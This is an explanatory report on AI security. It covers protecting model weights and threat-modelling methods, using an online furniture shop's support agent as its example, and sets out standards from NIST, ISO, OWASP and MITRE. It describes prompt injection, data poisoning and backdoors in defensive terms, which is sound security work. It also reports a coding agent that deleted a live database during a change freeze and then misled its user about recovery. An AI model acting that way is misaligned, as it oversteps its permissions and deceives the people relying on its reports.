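# Threat Modelling and Security Standards for AI Systems and Model Weights

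## What in an AI system needs protecting?

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with trained models and everything around them. Much of it is ordinary work with passwords, locked doors and software updates. The model is unusual because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing it line by line. They set up a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units joined by connections, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection until the network does its task well. Engineers call these strengths the model's weights. After training, the weights are stored in a file. For most purposes that file is the model, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

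*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system that a developer builds on it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. Many systems are now agents, in which the model plans a task and carries it out using tools such as a browser, a memory store or a computer's controls. Each addition makes the system more useful but also gives an intruder another target.

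### The parts, and how each can fail

The parts that need protecting follow from how developers build and run an AI system. They collect training data, much of it from the open internet, and clean it. They write training code and run it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to produce the weights. Servers then load the weights and turn users' prompts into outputs, a stage called inference. The model may use connected tools along the way. The hardware stands in a data centre with its own power, cooling, cabling and staff.

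Official bodies give similar lists. At its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the security guidance American organisations use, gave three examples of components: the model, the data pipeline and its storage, and the interfaces through which the system calls tools. According to the National Law Review's summary, NIST's later draft guidance urges organisations to keep an inventory of models, agents, datasets, permissions and access keys, and a map of how data flows between them. Keys and permissions are easy to overlook, and organisations don't revoke keys they have forgotten.

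Security specialists sort harm to any of these parts into three categories. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) defines them for the US government. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information. In Clayton State University's copy of *FIPS 199*, a loss of integrity is the unauthorised modification or destruction of information, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to it or its use. The three categories apply to an AI system as follows.

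| Part | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders read private or licensed records | Someone slips in false examples, and the model learns from them | Training or retraining stops |
| Training code | Rivals learn the methods behind the model | A changed line weakens the model or removes a safeguard | Engineers cannot repeat or repair the training |
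| Weights | An outsider holds a working copy of the model | The model in use differs from the one that the developer tested | The developer cannot run the model until it restores a copy |
| Servers | Intruders read passwords, traffic and whatever is in memory | Intruders run their own programs | Users lose the service |
| Connected tools | Outsiders read the mail, files or databases that the model can reach | An altered file or web page steers an agent into a wrong action | Agents cannot finish their tasks |
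| Prompts and outputs | Outsiders read what users asked and what they got back | Someone changes a request or an answer on its way | Missing records make misuse hard to investigate |
| Data centre | Spies learn the layout or read signals from the equipment | Someone swaps or alters a chip | A power or cooling failure halts everything inside |

Several of these losses occurred in the second half of 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who stole prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to such hosts, responded by removing 125 of their endpoints from its list of services eligible for "zero data retention". That label covers what the host itself keeps, so an intruder could still copy the traffic.

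A second case shows how attackers can move from one part of a system to another. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two intrusions at Fireworks, a hosting company with more than 10,000 customers. In the first, criminals took billing details and secrets, the digital credentials that people and programs use to gain access. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud provider, moved from there to Fireworks' development machines, ran their own program on them and reached customers' datasets. Attackers can also be AI agents. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

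Under FIPS 199, an agency also rates the possible impact of each kind of loss as low, moderate or high, and the worst of the three ratings sets the category of the whole system. A developer who applied this method to the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) would probably rate confidentiality and integrity high and availability somewhat lower. The developer can restore deleted weights from a backup but cannot make disclosed weights secret again. Backups also make confidentiality harder to protect, because each one is another copy to guard.

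### Why the weights get special attention

RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out the standard case for protecting model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training a frontier model takes large amounts of computing power and data, as well as research know-how, and the results end up in one file that can be copied. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

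Rebuilding such a model from scratch would require all of those inputs. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together). RAND notes that the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Whatever it costs to run the model, the thief avoids the much higher cost of training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a million dollars would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or roughly 150 billion words.

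A developer also cannot control how a stolen copy of its model is used. When users reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and roll out a fix to everybody at once. None of these measures work on a copy running on somebody else's machines. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief does not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage a company to deploy its models carefully. Weight theft therefore threatens public safety as well as trade secrets, at least for models whose abilities could do serious harm.

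RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to protect than the other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorise it and take it elsewhere. Much training data comes from public sources, so the developer never had sole control of it. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole weight file. Staff and customers need the model's answers, which a company can supply through a narrow interface that never exposes the weights. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, concludes that these are harder to protect than weights because they are spread so widely, though it does not consider the task hopeless.

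The size of the file matters for both attacker and defender, and the arithmetic is short. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 2 terabytes.

Model weights of about two terabytes fit on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second network line. RAND thinks the large size of frontier models helps defenders, since terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a few pages of text. But size helps less than the raw figure suggests. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress weights much further than a company that has to run them at speed.

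Developers cannot simply keep the weights offline. Customers expect the model to be available all day, so working copies have to sit on machines that take requests from the internet. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes how these copies are placed on rented chips, in shared data centres and across several regions, where the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. Most of the difficulty in protecting weights arises because they are most exposed when they are in use, which is also when they are most valuable.

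Specialists seem to agree that protecting model weights deserves priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Two of the ten items rated most important were hardware protections that cover weights. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking reflects informed opinion and doesn't measure how often weights are stolen.

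### Two leaks that nobody could undo

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that was strong for its time, and offered the weights to researchers approved case by case. Early in March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, as the news site CyberScoop reported. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) explained that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Three months later, by which time Meta could not recall the copies, two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to its chief executive to demand an explanation. In their letter, on the website of Senator Blumenthal's office, they complained that the full model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight".

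The second leak came in January 2024, when a model named Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan and users began to suspect that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it, and VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy of an older model and contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a copy but not recover it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that, in early tests by users, the model still matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

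Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. In both, the developer had given the file to people outside the company and could no longer control it. This is consistent with the finding of Bengio and colleagues that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight *theft*. However, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, since a careful thief has strong reason to keep quiet and a victim has some reason to as well. The two leaks do show that release cannot be reversed. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but others will have stored the file or posted it elsewhere.

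Weight security concerns models whose weights are not published. Once weights are public, RAND points out, guarding any particular copy against theft has no value. Integrity still matters, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model wants to know that nobody has altered it on the way. Companies release open-weight models for good reasons: researchers can study them, small firms can build on them, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Some people argue that good open-weight models make it pointless to guard closed ones. Whether they are right depends on how much a rival can get without stealing anything.

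### Threat, vulnerability, risk and control

These four words have settled meanings in security work, and the LLaMA leak illustrates all of them. A threat, in the definition that recurs in NIST's glossary entry *threat*, is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation through an information system. Floods and spies can both be threats. For LLaMA, the threat was a recipient who would pass the file on. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. Here it was the decision to hand over the file itself, after vetting that Senator Hawley's office called minimal in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

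Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A leak of LLaMA was likely because many people received the weights in a single file. The harm from a leak depended on what people could do with the model, so the same weakness would matter far more in a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a risk. For example, Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers send in queries, though this would have made some research impossible. RAND's five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, are sets of controls, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

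NIST's definition includes harm to other organisations and to the nation, which matters a great deal for AI. A company that counts only its own losses will spend no more on protecting a model than the model is worth to the company. That may be too little if a stolen model could injure people outside the company, and outsiders then have a reason to ask how the company protects it.

### Five kinds of rule

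The documents that set out what companies should do differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them. A voluntary framework is an organised set of aims and questions that an organisation adapts to its own case. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the best-known example, and a draft NIST profile applies it to AI. Such a framework has no pass mark. A technical standard sets out requirements or methods in enough detail for someone else to check whether an organisation has followed them.

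An organisation is certified when an independent auditor examines it and confirms in writing that it meets a named standard. The certificate covers only the parts of the business that the auditor examined, so a certificate for a company's office network does not show that the machines holding its model weights meet the standard.

A company policy is a promise that a developer writes for itself and can change. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. These are company policies, though their names can mislead. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach.

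A voluntary standard can also become binding. Private firms may ignore FIPS 199, a technical standard, but the Federal Information Security Management Act requires American federal agencies to follow it. A contract can have a similar effect when a customer insists on a certificate before buying. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of frontier AI were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had started to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

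## How is a threat model for an AI system built?

Whichever of these rules applies to a company, it first has to work out what could go wrong with its own system. Security engineers do this by building a threat model, a structured account of what they want to protect, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and which attacks matter most. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling for applications containing a language model, mentions four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack that cover the whole process: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

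A hypothetical online furniture shop illustrates the method. The shop downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on three years of customer records, and runs it as a support agent. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up and changes orders in a database, and sends replies.

### Drawing the system

Engineers usually start with a data flow diagram, a drawing of how information moves through the system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities (people and systems outside the firm), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them.

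In the shop's diagram, a customer's email arrives at the agent program, which adds the shop's instructions and sends everything to the model server. The model responds with a request, such as to look up an order. The agent program carries out the request through its own database account and returns the result to the model. The model then drafts a reply, and the agent program sends it. The diagram also covers training. Old emails and orders go from the database into a fine-tuning set, which a training program uses to turn the downloaded model into the shop's own weight file.

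Next the engineers mark the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parties that deserve different amounts of trust. The shop has an obvious one where email comes in, because anyone can write to it. The downloaded model crosses another, and the old emails cross one on their way into the fine-tuning set, since strangers wrote those too. The boundary between the model and the database is easier to miss because both run on machines that the shop controls. But a customer's email can influence the model's requests to the database, so the agent program should treat every request as if a stranger had typed it.

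### STRIDE, category by category

Once the diagram is done, the engineers ask what could go wrong at each element. Microsoft's STRIDE method, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call the de facto baseline, gives them six kinds of threat to look for and is named after the initials of those threats.

Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, for instance by forging a customer's email address to redirect a delivery. Tampering means changing something without permission, such as the weight file or the fine-tuning examples. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If the agent issues a refund and the shop keeps only the final email, the shop cannot tell whether the customer asked for the money, the model made a mistake or an employee stepped in.

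Information disclosure covers any leak, including a reply that contains another customer's address. Denial of service makes the system unusable or too expensive to run, and a few thousand very long emails might be enough. Elevation of privilege means gaining permissions one should not have. A customer is allowed to see only their own orders, but the agent's database account can read everybody's, so a customer who can steer the agent can use its wider permissions. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service correspond to losses of integrity, confidentiality and availability in FIPS 199. The other three threats concern identity, records and permissions.

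Not every category applies to every element. In the usual version, engineers check external entities for spoofing and repudiation, processes for all six categories, and stores and flows for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. This adds up quickly. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a modest business system with 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows, for which the method produces

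(2 × 2) + (10 × 6) + (7 × 3) + (27 × 3) = 166 questions.

Many of the answers will be dull, but the method makes people look at parts of the system they would otherwise skip, such as the logs.

### What AI adds

Engineers designed STRIDE for ordinary software, and some of its assumptions don't hold for language models. The most serious difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A database programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model working for a shop receives the shop's instructions and a customer's email as one stretch of text, and nothing in the format forces it to follow only the shop's instructions. An email can therefore contain a sentence telling the model to send somebody else's order history, an attack that security specialists call prompt injection.

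How much harm an injection can do depends on the system around the model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three. If the shop removed any one of them, an attacker could no longer use an email to steal customer records, though other attacks would remain possible.

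A model's behaviour is also statistical. The same malicious email may fail many times and then work. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times still has about a 61% chance of never seeing it work (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A test that finds no successful attack is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for ordinary software, and a defence that works 99% of the time may not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

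Attackers can also manipulate a model through its training data. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from live conversations, was withdrawn within about a day in 2016 after users fed it coordinated abuse. The shop would run a similar risk if it kept retraining on incoming email. Skilled attackers can plant subtler behaviour, including backdoors that stay hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Training data can also leak, because a model may memorise records and repeat them later.

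Finally, a model with tools can act, so a bad decision by the support agent changes an order, whereas a chatbot's bad answer misleads one reader. Harmful actions don't always require an attacker. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a change freeze, then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered.

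### Where to look up known attacks

Several organisations publish catalogues of AI threats, so threat modellers do not have to compile their own list from nothing. The most detailed is ATLAS, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at one stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. According to CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones cover how an attacker gains access to a model, from sending queries to holding its weights, and how the attacker prepares an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

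ATLAS is growing fast, and in September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). That release also began to grade the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades help the shop judge how likely an attack is, which it would otherwise have little basis for doing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and added many techniques against agents. MITRE (2026) has also mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and defenders can hope to block.

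The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, argues that ATLAS depends on documented attacks, covers agents incompletely and doesn't prescribe controls. MITRE's 2026 additions to ATLAS partly address the objection about agents. ATLAS lists mitigations, but a firm still has to decide which ones it needs.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), usually cited as AI 100-2, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. It covers both predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts, and generative AI. With shared definitions, the shop, its auditor and its cloud provider can mean the same thing by "poisoning". However, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) compares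 its own list of attacks with AI 100-2 and ATLAS, and finds no counterpart in either for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model for harmful ends.

Developers short of time tend to use lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of ten risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives them in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs), supply chain weaknesses, training data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (requests that run up costs or crowd out other users), misinformation, leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see, flaws in the searchable stores a model fetches documents from, and improper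 output handling.

For the first time, the project compared its experts' votes with a record of what had gone wrong. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incidents and could sort 6,639 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts would also be low if the experts were overrating the danger. The shop's own diagram is a better guide to its risk, because it shows an agent with all three parts of Willison's combination reading email from strangers.

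OWASP's list of risks for language models is a poor guide to weight theft. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft as a category and that the 2026 edition kept the same ten risks in a new order. A team using only this list could easily overlook that the shop's weight file may contain traces of its customers' records.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which it released in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. One risk on the list is goal hijacking, where an attacker replaces the agent's task. The attack may unfold over many steps.

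MAESTRO is a method for finding threats to agents layer by layer. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider world of agents and users. Engineers ask what could go wrong in each layer and then how a failure in one could spread to another. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* applies the method to a booking agent. One threat it finds in the model layer is that the agent might run short of computing power. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, opened *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for peer review in June. This version has ten layers in three domains, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management running across the others. That is probably more structure than a single support agent needs. It is more useful when several agents pass work to one another, because STRIDE examines one element at a time and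 can miss a failure that builds up across them.

### Attack trees

Engineers draw an attack tree to show how an attacker would combine threats, which a list does not show. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below are ways to reach it. OR branches are alternatives, while AND branches are steps that the attacker must all complete. RAND's attack vectors for stealing weights could serve as branches of a much larger tree.

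Suppose an attacker wants to read other customers' records at the shop. The figures below are invented estimates of what each step would cost them.

- By email: write a message that the agent obeys ($500) AND use its access to all records ($0) AND have it send them out ($0). Total: $500.
- Through a staff account: trick an employee into revealing a password ($2,000) AND defeat the second login check ($8,000). Total: $10,000.
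- Through the weights: break into the model server ($50,000) AND extract memorised records from the stolen file ($5,000). Total: $55,000.

An attacker has to pay for every step in an AND but only for the cheapest alternative in an OR, so reaching the goal costs $500. If the shop restricts the agent to the orders of the customer who wrote in, the email route closes and the cost rises to $10,000. Better defences against injection would then do little to protect against this goal, because the cheapest remaining attack goes through the staff accounts. An attacker may also find a branch that the tree leaves out. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to generate such trees and match their steps to catalogued techniques, which may help to find missing branches.

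### Ranking the threats

The shop cannot fix everything at once. A common way to set priorities is to score each threat's likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (expected) and its impact from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (could ruin the firm), then multiply the two scores. The shop's list might look like this.

| Component | Threat | STRIDE category | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Injected instructions make the agent reveal other customers' records | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | 5 | 4 | 20 |
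| Agent's database account | The agent alters or deletes orders on a large scale | Tampering | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Customer identity | A forged address redirects a delivery | Spoofing | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Weight file | An intruder copies the weights and extracts records from them | Information disclosure | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Replies | The model repeats details that it memorised in training | Information disclosure | 3 | 3 | 9 |
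| Model server | A flood of long emails runs up costs and delays replies | Denial of service | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Logs | Nobody can establish who ordered a refund | Repudiation | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Downloaded model | Somebody altered the model before the shop received it | Tampering | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning set | Planted examples teach the model harmful behaviour | Tampering | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The threat to the fine-tuning set ranks last because the shop trained its model once, on old emails that nobody wrote with an attack in mind. If a manager decides to retrain every month on new email, anyone who writes to the support address can try to influence the next model. The likelihood then rises from 1 to 4 and the score from 4 to 16, which moves the threat from last place to second.

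Published severity scores depend on the setting they were assigned for, so a score copied from somebody else's threat model can mislead. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives an attack that wastes a model's computing power a higher score in a setting where the attacker needs no special privileges.

### Should anyone multiply these scores?

The whole table is open to a mathematical objection because it multiplies ordinal scores, which give an order but no distances, like finishing places in a race. Multiplication treats an impact of 4 as twice as bad as an impact of 2, although the scores only show that it is worse.

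Attaching real quantities to the scores reveals the problem. Suppose likelihood scores of 1 to 5 stand for yearly chances of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 90%, and impact scores of 1 to 5 stand for losses of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. Both sets of quantities keep the order of the scores. The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss.

| Threat | Score | Chance × loss | Expected yearly loss |
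|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 20 | 90% × $1 million | $900,000 |
| Agent damages orders | 15 | 10% × $10 million | $1,000,000 |
| Forged address | 12 | 30% × $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Stolen weights | 10 | 3% × $10 million | $300,000 |
| Altered download | 5 | 1% × $10 million | $100,000 |

Stolen weights scored second, below the forged address, but they cost ten times as much and now rank first. The altered download also ranks above the forged address.

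People who use scores reply that the dollar figures are also guesses. The shop has no records to support an estimate of a 3% yearly chance of weight theft, and a precise-looking number may persuade a manager more than it should. Scores are quick to assign, and if one engineer gives a threat a 2 and a colleague gives it a 4, they at least learn that they disagree. These are fair reasons to sort threats into rough groups, but I am much less convinced that a threat scoring 12 should rank above one scoring 10. Scoring works worst for rare disasters, and weight theft would be one for most developers.

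A few simple precautions help. The shop can write down what each score stands for, so that two people who both choose 4 mean the same thing. If each step on either scale multiplies the underlying likelihood or impact by roughly the same factor, the scores behave like logarithms, so adding them is sounder than multiplying them. The shop can also review every threat with an impact of 5, however unlikely. Firms with better data can estimate losses directly, and the *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) links AI threats to categories of business loss for this purpose.

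### Choosing controls and starting again

For each threat near the top, the shop decides whether to reduce the risk, drop the feature that creates it, insure against it or accept it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can then do. So the shop gives the agent a database account that can open only the current customer's orders, and confirms the customer's identity through its website, since anyone can forge an email address. A person approves large refunds. These limits hold even when the model misbehaves, whereas instructions to the model may not.

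Other controls belong earlier in the diagram. The shop can strip names and addresses from the fine-tuning set, compare the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists, and cap the number of emails it processes from each sender. NIST's control overlays list more safeguards for AI systems. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the donated Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits while an agent is running.

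After choosing controls, the engineers score the threats again. With the restricted account, an injected email can expose far less, so its impact might fall from 4 to 2 and its score from 20 to 10. The engineers should repeat the exercise after any incident and whenever the shop adds a tool, changes the model or starts using a new source of data. The monthly retraining plan, for example, turned a minor threat into a major one without adding a component to the diagram.

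### Do these methods find the threats that matter?

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three AI threat-modelling methods on a real firm's system, which resembles the furniture shop's. The firm's system reads customers' emails and attachments, draws on customer records and writes market reports. Nine of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list applied to it. Two of the methods found four of these nine risks, and the third found three. All three missed supply chain weaknesses, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaks of the system's hidden instructions, and misinformation.

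These results come from a single system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP category. The gaps are still worrying, because excessive agency, now third on OWASP's list, is the weakness that makes the support agent dangerous. The methods did best on threats that enter through a model's inputs, and poorly on threats that depend on suppliers or on what happens to the output afterwards. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* also warns that academic work favours novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate real incidents.

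Language models can help to fill such gaps, at least on one measure. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool with ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, which ran on GPT-5. Both tools were given diagrams and descriptions of two practice applications, deliberately built with 70 security flaws between them. Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the flaws, and ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65. One of the applications was a banking app with an AI support feature, and ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in that feature while Microsoft's tool found none.

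The comparison makes ThreMoLIA look somewhat better than it is. Its best result for the bank combined two runs that had extra documentation. Given only a diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. The measure also doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool that produces a very long list has an advantage.

LLM-based tools have done less well in comparisons with human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools did especially badly at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs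 produced plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but their output did not match the depth or reliability of expert work.

Language models have had trouble even sorting threats into STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five commercial models classified six threats to 5G mobile networks. According to a summary in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), the models misread the viewpoint of some threats and had difficulty identifying secondary ones. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also tested eight small open models in 52 configurations on six 5G threats and found none reliable enough. Extra training on security or telecoms text did not consistently help.

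Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the results probably understate what a firm could get from a model today. The shop could reasonably have a current model draft its list of threats, then spend its engineers' time on the agent's permissions and its suppliers, where all three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested found no threats.

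## What do general risk-management standards ask for?

The furniture shop could build its threat model without a standard, but it would need one once an outsider, such as an insurer or a large customer, wanted to know whether its security was good enough. Several organisations publish documents for this purpose, and their requirements differ considerably. For example, the second-ranked threat on the shop's list was an agent whose database account lets it change or delete any order. A management standard requires the shop to put somebody in charge of such risks and to review them regularly. An outcome profile states a result, such as that the shop controls every account its software uses, without specifying how to achieve it. A control list names the safeguard, which here is least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the permissions its job requires.

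### Running a risk process

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. "Govern" applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while a team can apply the other three functions to a single system at a particular stage of its life.

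For the shop, the engineers would map the risk by identifying that strangers write to the agent. They might measure it by sending several hundred malicious emails and counting how many work. They would manage it by giving the agent a database account with fewer permissions.

Security is a small part of the framework. "Secure and resilient" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST lists, along with others such as fairness, privacy and reliability. NIST refers readers to its other frameworks for cybersecurity. It is now revising the document because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes don't concern the protection of weights.

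Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish two standards on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Managers set a policy, staff assess the risks and choose controls, internal auditors check the work, and managers correct any problems. An outside auditor can then certify the system. An independent guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "certifiable complement" to NIST's framework.

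A developer that follows either ISO/IEC standard should end up listing its weights as something valuable. The developer then decides for itself how well to guard them.

### Reaching listed outcomes

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function has categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes a result. A "community profile" adds advice on those results for one setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile for AI with three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including their weights. "Defend" covers using AI in an organisation's own cyber defence. "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI, so it is relevant even to firms that use no AI.

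A sample row in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from an April meeting, shows how the areas differ. The row covers PR.AA-01, the subcategory under which an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware.

- Secure: AI systems may need identities of their own, so that staff can trace an action back to the system that took it.
- Defend: AI may catch the misuse of a credential that older rules would miss. Defensive AI agents need traceable identities too.
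- Thwart: standard practices apply, although AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials.

The "thwart" entry has the highest priority in the sample, although it recommends no new measures. AI has made an old weakness more dangerous, and the remedy is to apply existing measures properly.

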